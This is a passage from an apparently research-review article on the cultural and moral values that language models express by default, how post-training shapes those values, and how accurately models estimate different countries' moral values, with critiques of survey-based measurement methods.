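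Some of the convergence follows from the method. The model's score for a country depends only on the languages of the survey there. Portugal and Brazil have identical scores because both surveys were entirely in Portuguese. English makes up 86% of Kenya's score, so it must be close to Britain's, whatever the model has learned about Kenya. Comparing only countries that share no survey language would show how much convergence remains. But the lack of difference is real for a Kenyan who asks in English, because the model receives the same question it would from someone in Britain.

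## Whose values models express when no culture is named

Researchers usually study a model's default values by comparing its answers to international survey questions with those of people in different countries. The results suggest that models lean toward Western values, although the position of any single model is uncertain. Post-training seems to produce a good part of this lean, so the amount of training text from each population probably can't explain all of it.

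### Placing a model on the cultural map

The usual tool is the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges societies by their answers to the World Values Survey. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the map's horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and its vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies on the left tend to put security first, while those on the right are more tolerant and more politically active. Religion and obedience matter more in societies toward the bottom. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes account for about 71% of the variation between societies.

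The map uses ten measures: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, and two short indexes, one of political priorities and one of personal autonomy. Only the measures on homosexuality and abortion record moral judgments, so the map shows values in a broad sense.

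Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on the map in five steps:

1. They averaged each country's answers to each question, for 88 countries.
2. They converted the averages to standard scores, which show how far a country is from the mean of all countries. This is necessary because the answer scales differ. In the version that *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists, trust has two options and abortion has ten.
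3. They used principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums of the ten scores that capture the most variation between countries.
4. They rescaled the two sums to match the published map.
5. They asked each model the same ten questions and put its answers through the same calculation.

If *a* is the model's answer to a question, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the country averages, and *w* is the question's weight in the first sum, the horizontal position is

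*x = 1.81 · Σ w(a − m)/s + 0.38*

The vertical position uses the second set of weights and slightly different constants. Other studies calculate the positions differently. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, standardizes individual respondents' answers and gives every item on an axis the same weight.

The calculation treats a model's answer like a national average, which can place models at extreme positions. GPT-4o and three other models always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10. A country could average 10 only if every respondent chose 10. So a model that always gives a very tolerant country's most common answer can be placed farther to the right than that country.

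### Where models land

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as a "typical human". Its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. They also sampled 2,000 simulated respondents per prompt, and these clustered far more tightly than real respondents do, with many in exactly the same place. (The personas in the title are a proposed remedy.)

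The prompt is ambiguous, because the answers could reflect the model's own default or its estimate of what an average human thinks. If they are an estimate, it is a poor one, since most people live in Asia and Africa. Both readings suggest a Western lean, but the published map shows only this one model.

A well-known earlier study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2023), asked five GPT models the same ten questions. Their answers placed all five near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with 12 models from several countries. The table shows the ten they could place, along with the average position of the five earlier GPT models.

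| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models in the earlier study | 3.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |

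All ten models are on the self-expression side, including the four from Chinese developers. They differ widely on the traditional-secular axis. Some are more traditional than the average country, and the two smallest Qwen models are so secular that they don't fit on the published chart. The evidence for a Western default therefore comes mostly from the self-expression axis. A model far outside the range of real countries may be closest to a European country and still not resemble Europeans.

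### Moral foundations

The map includes few moral questions, so tests based on Moral Foundations Theory are closer to the subject. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six developers 116 short scenes of wrongdoing, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

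On average, models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The difference was largest for loyalty. This pattern is typical of American liberals. Newer and more capable models from most developers were farther from the American average, while models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to it.

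"Western" is therefore too broad a description of the default, and "American" may be wrong, because these models disagree with the average American in much the way that American liberals do. The study can't show whether they are closer to the average Swede or Brazilian, because its only human baseline is American. That sample is also about a decade old, and the newest models tested date from 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

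The theory fits the models only partly. Models that rated loyalty violations harshly also tended to be harsh about authority and sanctity, as the theory predicts. But harshness about care also correlated with harshness about authority and sanctity, and only weakly with harshness about fairness. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pairing of care with sanctity inside OLMo. Kirgis suggests that developers train models to avoid anything toxic, which would make them stricter about several foundations at once. Training could also explain the low loyalty ratings, since loyalty often conflicts with honesty in the scenes about it, and developers train for honesty directly.

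### Whether the answers reflect stable values

All these results rest on the assumption that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something stable. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, challenged this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with no neutral option. When they didn't force models to choose, even the most compliant of the ten models failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and five models picked one at most once. Most earlier studies had avoided this by forcing a choice, which Röttger and colleagues also tried, with instructions as strong as "or I will lose my job".

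Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" on the statement, but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, the overall scores of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B each varied by more than the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing an option, they switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the statements and never switched the other way, so the multiple-choice format probably encourages agreement.

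Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) extended the objection to culture in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international surveys, and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applications that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models to explain their ratings before giving them changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

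Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when GPT-4o had to favor one country, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They conclude that the ranking came from the format of the question. But a model might choose "no preference" because post-training taught it to give that answer, and still favor some countries when a task offers no neutral option, such as ranking applications for emergency aid. The experiment shows that the forced ranking doesn't hold for GPT-4o in general, but not that the ranking is meaningless.

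Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of this variation there is on the cultural map. For each model and question, they calculated

*noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture*

Here *σ_seed* is how much the answer varies when the same prompt is repeated, *σ_prompt* is how much it varies across 30 versions of the instructions, and *σ_culture* is how much average answers differ between models. The ratio was above 1 for 42% of the combinations. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the gap between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality changed in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama-3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, so it has no position on the map.

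Despite its name, *σ_culture* measures the spread between models, not between countries. If every model rated abortion almost equally justifiable, the ratio would be high even if all of them differed from Jordanians in the same way. A high ratio means researchers can't reliably tell models apart on that question, but the models could still share a lean.

Other evidence on instability is mixed. Libovický (2026) found in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that asking a model to reason first, or sampling its answers instead of taking the most likely one, can make it look more or less similar to human respondents. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, asked each query five times, answered more than half of them inconsistently in a subjective task. This is weak evidence about moral views because the task was predicting emojis.

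Defenders of survey tests reply that the direction of the results is more stable than the exact scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Political Compass Test with a finding by Rozado that models lean the same way on many questionnaires. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were fairly consistent on questions about values, but finds that DeepSeek models and mistral-medium-3.5 were less consistent. Khan and colleagues themselves say their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid.

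The results of these tests could still agree partly because most of the tests are English questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues compared models' multiple-choice answers with their free-text answers. On economic questions, most of the changes in free text were toward the right, so multiple choice may have exaggerated the models' left-wing lean. On social questions, which are closer to morality, most changes were toward more libertarian answers, so the models' permissiveness doesn't seem to be a product of multiple choice. It is reasonable to believe that models lean toward self-expression values, but not that a particular model is closer to Spain than to Sweden.

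### Before and after post-training

If the amount of text from each population produced this lean, base models should already have it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, were among the first to compare models before and after post-training. They asked two base models, and the chat models built on them, 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had also answered. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options with the share of people in each country who chose each option.

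In every case, post-training increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but it made little difference relative to Brazilians, Germans and Australians. The questions covered politics, media, technology and religion, so this was a test of opinions in general. Post-training pushed the models further toward American opinion, but this doesn't show that the base models were balanced.

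A later study, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), tested Llama 3.1 70B before post-training and after each of the three stages that turned it into the chat model Tulu 3. The stages were instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and training on tasks whose answers can be checked. Each version answered World Values Survey questions on behalf of real respondents from 12 countries, using short descriptions of them. The table shows the spread of each version's answers divided by the spread of the human answers, so 1 means the spreads are equal.

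| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Instruction tuning removed about half of the overall spread and created a gap between WEIRD countries and the rest. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The later stages changed little.

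Equal spread in the base model doesn't prove equal knowledge of all 12 countries, because random answers are also widely spread. The base model matched individual respondents 50% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always gives the most common answer to each question. But its answers weren't just noise, since their overall distribution was closer to the human one than any other model's in the study. The prompts also described particular respondents, so the study measured the models' population estimates, and the models' default values may have changed differently. The gap also isn't inevitable, since Qwen 3.5 9B had almost none.

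Rozado's work on political questionnaires fits the same account. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarizes it as showing that chat models lean left while their base versions are fairly neutral. This comparison has a similar weakness, because a base model that answers incoherently will also score near the center.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on different datasets. They then asked the models 550 open questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, rather than using questionnaires, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

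The instruction data largely determined which positions the models took. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Tuning on it raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, made the same model more supportive of immigration. Neither dataset was meant to teach values. Subsequent preference tuning on two popular datasets changed the models' positions much less, because the better and worse answers in most pairs differed in style but took nearly the same position. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took different positions, one common method of preference tuning changed the models' positions substantially.

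Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tuned three base models on survey answers, using groups of Americans who differed in party, education or religion. One group's majority view made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the examples. On questions that the training data covered, the models sided with the group with more examples more often than its share of the data. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of this effect. If the same happens with countries, a modest majority of examples that suit American readers could produce a strongly American default.

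Two findings suggest that post-training doesn't fully explain which values models express. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which developers train to score answers as a human judge would. The values that ten leading reward models favored depended on which pretrained model each was built from. This difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. Pretraining therefore affects values in ways that later training doesn't easily remove, although the researchers didn't trace the effect to text from particular populations.

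Post-training also affects models differently, and it doesn't make all of them more individualist. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with what a person wants. Instruction tuning made Llama much more willing to put the person's wishes first and Qwen slightly more so, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

### Who supplies the preference labels

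For many open models, no people judged which answers were better, so Western judges, a common explanation for the Western default, cannot directly account for it there. Ryan and colleagues report that Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr used preference labels from GPT-4. Of the four chat models they list, only Llama 2 Chat used human judgments, which Meta has not released. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets are often machine-written and scored by an existing reward model.

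When people did supply the labels, they were not always Western. Ryan and colleagues report that OpenAI aligned an early instruction-following model mostly with English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. If labelers simply passed on their own values, such a model should have some Southeast Asian tendencies. But labelers usually follow a developer's guidelines, so their judgments also reflect the developer's idea of a good answer. This would help explain why Kirgis found that models from the same developer cluster.

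Biased labels may also matter less than they seem to. Ryan and colleagues used 554 Reddit questions about countries to test the reward model used to train Starling. It rated almost every other country more negatively than the United States, but the chat model trained with it didn't appear to pick up this bias. This result and the small effect of preference tuning in *Value Drifts* suggest that whoever writes the instruction data has more influence than the people or models that rank answers.

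Language models also write much of the instruction data used to train new models. Zephyr's was machine-written and 99.9% English, and Tülu's included many shared conversations with ChatGPT. A model trained on such answers can inherit the defaults of the model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues showed that this happens even when the training data contains no explicit questions of opinion. Similar defaults in models from different countries may therefore come from a few early American chat models, though none of these studies tested this directly.

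### How much text frequency can explain

Text frequency probably explains part of the Western lean, but less of it than the usual account implies. Tao and colleagues attributed the GPT models' position to the mix of text in their training data. If this were the full explanation, models trained on a different mix of languages should appear elsewhere on the map. Yet all three Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on a large amount of Chinese text, are on the self-expression side. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that Qwen3-4B was worse at simulating Chinese respondents than American or Polish ones. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT, which its developers adapted to Arabic, because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

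Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in these comparisons in English, and a model trained on Chinese text might express more Chinese values in Chinese. Vicario and colleagues' results make a large change seem unlikely, since GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed close to the values of WEIRD countries in many languages, but that model comes from an American company.

Differences between models in the same family are also hard to explain by frequency in the training text. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which presumably share most of their training text, are almost five units apart on the map. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are about three units apart. Size, post-training or measurement noise must account for most of these differences.

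The American results are also hard to explain by counting text by country. If models defaulted to the values of the country with the most text, they should resemble the average American, but on moral foundations they don't. The people who write most online may be more liberal than the average citizen. If so, the default could reflect who writes the most rather than which country produces the most text. This is a guess, because none of the audits of training text measured the writers' moral views.

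Text frequency also influences which views a model learns and how well, which these tests don't measure. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a Nigerian pastor or a Danish student if its training data includes enough text from both. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer in one voice. When text from a population is scarce, the model may be unable to express that population's views. Post-training, whose data has less cultural content than the web, has more influence than text frequency over which of the remaining views becomes the default.

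The narrow spread of answers seems to come mainly from instruction tuning, at least in the one model researchers have tracked across training stages. It is harder to tell why the answers lean toward certain cultures' values. To separate the causes, researchers would have to pretrain several models on different proportions of, say, Arabic and English text, give them all the same post-training, and compare their default values in both languages. None of the studies described here did this, probably because pretraining is expensive.

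## How accurately models estimate the moral values of different populations

A model that gives Western answers by default may still be able to estimate the moral values of other populations accurately. To test this, researchers name a country, ask the model how people there would answer a moral questionnaire, and compare its estimates with real answers. The largest such test is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The models' estimates were least accurate for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, but they were also inaccurate for countries with huge amounts of training text, such as the United States.

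### Forty-eight countries and six values

The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries. They answered the newer questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, which covers care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) explains that authority includes defending traditions, and that purity covers bodily as well as spiritual contamination. Each value has six statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them.

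*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate the ratings that the average person in each country would give. They repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, or 2,160 per country. They weighted the human data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

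The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

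These models are old. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the test, came out in May 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the comparison with the leading models of 2026. Newer models may do better. In Ziaei's simulations of survey respondents, for example, Qwen 3.5 9B reproduced the spread of answers almost equally well for WEIRD and other countries. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) evaluates cultural alignment by having models write the morals of stories in several languages. This avoids rating scales, which cause several of the problems described below.

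### Calculating the distance

To sum up a model's error for a country, the researchers calculated the Euclidean distance between its estimates and the survey averages. If *mₖ* is the model's estimate for value *k* and *hₖ* is the survey average, the distance over the six values is

*d = √( Σ (mₖ − hₖ)² )*

The table shows this calculation for two invented countries. The errors roughly follow the pattern reported for a Western country (A) and a non-Western one (B).

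| Value | A: survey | A: model | A: squared error | B: survey | B: model | B: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.01 |
| Equality | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.01 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Proportionality | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.04 |
| Loyalty | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.09 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.09 |
| Authority | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.16 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.81 |
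| Sum | | | 0.56 | | | 1.60 |

The distance is √0.56 ≈ 0.75 for A and √1.60 ≈ 1.26 for B. A model half a point off on every value would have a distance of 1.22.

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so purity alone accounts for half of B's total. The distance also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Only the separate differences show that the model's estimates are too high on five values for A and too low on five values for B.

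In this example, the model correctly estimates that people in country B care more about purity than people in country A, but it puts the difference at 0.6 points when it is really 1.6.

### Why the estimates for Western countries were wrong

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reflect Western values more accurately than others, which suggests that having more text about a population helps somewhat. But the models still overestimated how morally concerned Americans, Canadians and Australians are, even though much has been written about these populations, so too little text is probably not the only reason models misjudge populations.

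One possible reason is that people present their most earnest side when they write about morality. Few people post online that they are fairly indifferent to the suffering of strangers, but survey respondents can indicate this with a low rating. Atari suggests that the errors probably reflect both cultural biases in the training data and how developers adapt models for use as chatbots.

The question put to the model may also contribute to overestimates. Suppose 55% of a country's people rate a statement about care 5 and the other 45% rate it 2. The survey average is 3.65, but a model that reports the most common answer will give 5. Such a model would overestimate the average wherever most people choose the top of the scale, even if it represents the population's answers accurately.

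A single tendency could also explain the errors in both directions. A model that pulls its estimates for every country toward the same middle profile will overestimate ratings where they are low and underestimate them where they are high. If Western respondents give lower ratings on average, this will look like favoritism toward the West even though the model treats all countries alike. The finding that models capture little of the world's moral diversity fits this explanation.

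Non-Western countries with low ratings would help distinguish compression from a bias against non-Western populations. If models overestimate moral concern in these countries, compression is the better explanation. If models underestimate it, they are probably treating non-Western populations differently.

The study's title uses "stereotyping" to mean the tendency to credit groups like one's own with more good qualities than other groups. The word does not refer here to exaggerating common stereotypes. The models underestimate how much people in Nigeria and Indonesia value purity, whereas a model that exaggerated the common stereotype that people there are very religious would overestimate it.

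### Checks on language, theory and press freedom

The researchers tested whether English prompts caused the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and then prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini's default values stayed close to those of WEIRD countries in many languages.

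They also checked whether the pattern depended on Moral Foundations Theory by using a questionnaire based on a rival theory, Morality-as-Cooperation. In this theory, morality consists of seven ways of cooperating, including helping family, returning favors and being brave. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a few badly chosen statements about purity or equality. But people rate statements in both questionnaires, so differences in how populations use rating scales could affect both tests.

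Atari notes that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could help because it publishes more open moral argument than a controlled press, which repeats official views. Press control could matter most for small languages such as Uyghur, in which state media supply a large share of the training text. But countries with a free press also tend to be rich and to have many people online, and these advantages may explain any difference in accuracy. China and Iceland would make a useful comparison because China has little press freedom but a great deal of text in Chinese, while Iceland has a free press but little text in Icelandic.

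### Why other studies report high correlations

Other studies look more encouraging because they measure correlations instead of distances. In 2023, Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu tested whether English-only models had learned the moral norms of different countries. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) summarizes their results. GPT-3's scores correlated with World Values Survey answers from 55 countries at 0.35 to 0.41, and with a smaller Pew Research Center survey at 0.50 to 0.66. The models did worse on non-Western countries. Fine-tuning on survey data improved their estimates across countries but worsened their estimates of English moral norms.

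*EvalMORAAL* tests 20 models on the same two surveys. Each model first recalls a country's main norms about a topic, then reasons about whether people there accept it, and finally gives a score from −1 to 1. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.89. The average correlation across models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions, with low correlations in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

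A model can reach a correlation of 0.89 with human moral ratings without capturing any difference between countries. Suppose people in one invented country rate divorce at 0.2 and stealing at −0.9, and people in another rate them at −0.4 and −0.95. A model that answers −0.1 for divorce and −0.9 for stealing in both countries has a correlation of 0.89 with the four human scores. Its answers reflect only that people condemn stealing more than divorce. The headline figures pool 19 topics and 55 countries, so they combine accuracy about topics with accuracy about cultures. Calculating the correlation across countries for one topic at a time would be a better test.

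Correlations also ignore errors that affect every answer equally. A model that rated every act half a point too acceptable would keep its score.

The regional gap is also hard to interpret. Small errors barely lower the correlation in a country where people accept divorce and homosexuality but condemn theft, because the human scores are far apart. Errors of the same size lower it much more where people condemn nearly all 19 acts and the scores are close together. Part of the difference between 0.82 and 0.61 may therefore come from the range of the human scores rather than from how accurately the models estimate them.

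The figures also change with the setup. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.50 between GPT-4o's ratings and the World Values Survey when the model did not first recall the country's norms. It reports a correlation of 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B, based on the probabilities the model assigned to opposite judgments, such as "right" and "wrong". *EvalMORAAL* reports 0.66 for the same model with nearly the same method and does not explain the difference.

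In the earlier study, the errors were largest for political violence, suicide and stealing, and smallest for the death penalty, euthanasia and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. The large errors on stealing are odd, because people around the world agree about stealing more than about almost anything else in the survey, as Mohammadi and colleagues found. The scoring may explain these errors, because the researchers stretched most models' scores to fill the whole range from −1 to 1, while the human scores for stealing are all near the bottom. Large errors on stealing are therefore poor evidence that models misunderstand other cultures.

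### Results that do not fit the regional pattern

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open models answer the newer moral foundations questionnaire as people from 19 countries. Münker generated 50 sets of answers for each model and country and compared them with human averages.

| Family | Smaller model | Error | Larger model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.1 8B | 1.64 | 3.3 70B | 2.01 |
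| Mistral | 7B | 3.49 | 123B | 1.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.82 | 72B | 1.14 |

Larger models were not consistently more accurate. The larger Mistral model was much more accurate than the smaller one, but the larger Llama and Qwen models were less accurate than their smaller versions.

Münker's published errors don't support the paper's conclusion that models represent Western perspectives better. Averaged over all six models, the error is 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. Without Mistral 7B, which did far worse than the rest, the gap widens, with averages of 1.17 and 0.90. Nigeria and Morocco, which the 48-country study says models underestimate, are both among the seven countries with the lowest errors.

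This is weak evidence against the 48-country study, because the reported errors look wrong. Münker describes them as average differences on a scale from 1 to 5, which cannot exceed 4, but reports an error of 4.79 for Mistral 7B on Egypt. Comparisons between countries may still hold if the same mistake affects every figure.

Ranking countries by model error can be misleading. Five of the six models had their largest error for Japan, while Mistral 7B had its smallest. But for 34 of the 36 statements, Mistral 7B's answers did not differ significantly between countries. A model that gives every country nearly the same profile will be most accurate for whichever country happens to be closest to that profile. Researchers should therefore compare a model's errors with those from assigning the world average to every country. If the model's errors are no smaller, they provide no evidence that it knows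 how countries differ.

Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, gave significantly different answers by country on all but two statements and had the lowest errors overall.

### When a model's own ethics shapes its view of other cultures

Bad estimates may have causes other than missing knowledge. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) tested whether models reject other cultures' norms because these norms clash with what the models represent as right and wrong.

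Ramezani and Xu trained a linear probe on about 6,700 everyday scenarios that people in the United States, Canada and Britain had labeled as right or wrong. In the best model, the probe sorted new scenarios correctly 82% of the time. The probe's weights gave a direction that they call embedded ethics. They then had twelve open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters judge 1,818 short stories about social norms from 75 countries, such as one about a guest in Lebanon who presents flowers with both hands. For each story, they calculated the cosine similarity between the model's hidden state and the ethics direction.

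Among stories that local people would find acceptable, models leaned more toward rejecting those less aligned with the ethics direction. The correlation between alignment and rejection was −0.30 in Llama-2 13B and −0.55 in its instruction-tuned version. In Mistral 7B, it was −0.50 before instruction tuning and −0.70 after. The smallest Gemma model showed almost no correlation. Acceptable norms from North America, Europe and Central Asia were the most aligned with the ethics direction, and those from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa were the least. Norms from low-income countries were also less aligned than those from high-income countries.

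The stories deliberately leave out the country. In one, Sam greets an acquaintance with a quick "Hi" and walks on, and the correct answer is that this is unacceptable. A model cannot infer which country's norms to apply, so the test measures its default norms more than its estimates of different populations' values.

A second test, with 1,227 multiple-choice questions about 45 regions, did name the place. In five of the six instruction-tuned models, the correct answers that the model missed were less aligned with the ethics direction than the ones it chose. This is better evidence than the first test that a model's own ethics affects its estimates. Both tests are mostly about etiquette, though, so the effect on estimates of moral norms could be larger or smaller.

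Ramezani and Xu also tested for a causal effect by pushing the hidden states of two Llama-2 models toward the ethics direction. The models then judged the stories more accurately, but they also approved of unacceptable behavior more often. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 0.68 on this test, and both versions of Llama-2 7B scored 0.56 or lower before the change. That model may therefore have improved because it became more likely to approve of behavior in general.

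If a model's own ethics distorts its estimates, adding training text about a country may not be enough to correct them. The training data could state many times that a norm is acceptable in Lebanon, and the model could still lean toward "no" when asked whether it is, especially after instruction tuning.

### Weak points in the human data

The surveys used to check the models' estimates have problems too. The main sample in the 48-country study came from the internet, so its respondents are probably better educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for this. If offline Moroccans care more about purity than online ones, models underestimate the country's concern with purity by even more than the study found.

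Populations also use rating scales differently. In some countries, people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and in others they avoid the ends of the scale. In the moral foundations questionnaire, agreeing with a statement always raises the score, because none of the 36 statements expresses a lack of moral concern. A country where people readily agree will therefore score high on all six values. When a model underestimates that country's "overall moral concern", the error may reflect how people there answer surveys rather than a moral difference.

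Researchers can partly check for this by subtracting each profile's own average before calculating the distance, so that only the relative importance of the values counts. In the worked example, this lowers the distance for country A from 0.75 to 0.48 and for country B from 1.26 to 0.80. The model still does worse on B, but the difference shrinks from 0.52 to 0.32. However, the correction also removes any real difference in overall moral concern.

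How a study counts missing answers can also change a country's score. Suppose 20% of respondents refuse to answer a question about homosexuality, and the rest average 3 on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. If the refusals are left out, the country scores −0.56 on the final scale, which runs from −1 to 1. In their earlier study, Mohammadi and colleagues counted a refusal as 0 on the original scale, below the lowest possible answer, which would lower the score to −0.69. *EvalMORAAL* appears to count it as 0 on the final scale, halfway between the extremes, which would raise the score to −0.44. Refusals are probably most common where a subject is most sensitive, so the way they are counted affects some countries much more than others.

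Different surveys may not agree about which countries care most about a value. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the moral foundations questionnaire with World Values Survey questions on similar themes in 15 countries. The two surveys ranked the countries similarly on purity, loyalty and authority, with correlations of at least 0.84, but the correlations on the other foundations were weak or negative. Three language models had matched the survey questions to the foundations, so poor matches may partly explain the disagreement. Still, the finding that models underestimate purity is better supported than the finding that they overestimate care.

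All of these studies also reduce each country to an average. Nigeria's population is about half Muslim and half Christian, and a model could estimate the national average well while describing both groups badly.

### Whether the amount of text predicts the errors

No published study appears to have tested whether errors in moral estimates shrink as the amount of text about a country grows. Ramezani and Xu propose a similar test for future work, which would compare norms that appear often in training text with those that appear rarely.

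The regional results mostly fit the frequency explanation. In both the 48-country study and *EvalMORAAL*, models did worst in regions with relatively little training text. The overestimates for the United States and Münker's results for Japan fit it less well. Japanese has more crawled pages per speaker than English, yet five of the six models made their largest errors on Japan. These errors may depend more on how often Japanese respondents avoid high ratings than on how much Japanese text is in the training data.

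A large amount of text about a country can still misrepresent its people's moral values. If most English text about Nigeria covers fraud and armed conflict, training on more of it could make a model's estimates of Nigerians' values less accurate. A count of training text would therefore have to separate text written by a population from text written about it.

A simple regression for each country would look like this:

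*error = a + b₁ · log(text) + b₂ · income + b₃ · press freedom + b₄ · distance from the world average*

The frequency explanation predicts that *b₁* is negative, meaning that models make smaller errors for countries with more text than for otherwise similar countries with less. This would be hard to establish with 48 countries because the predictors are correlated. For example, countries with larger economies also tend to appear more often in training text.

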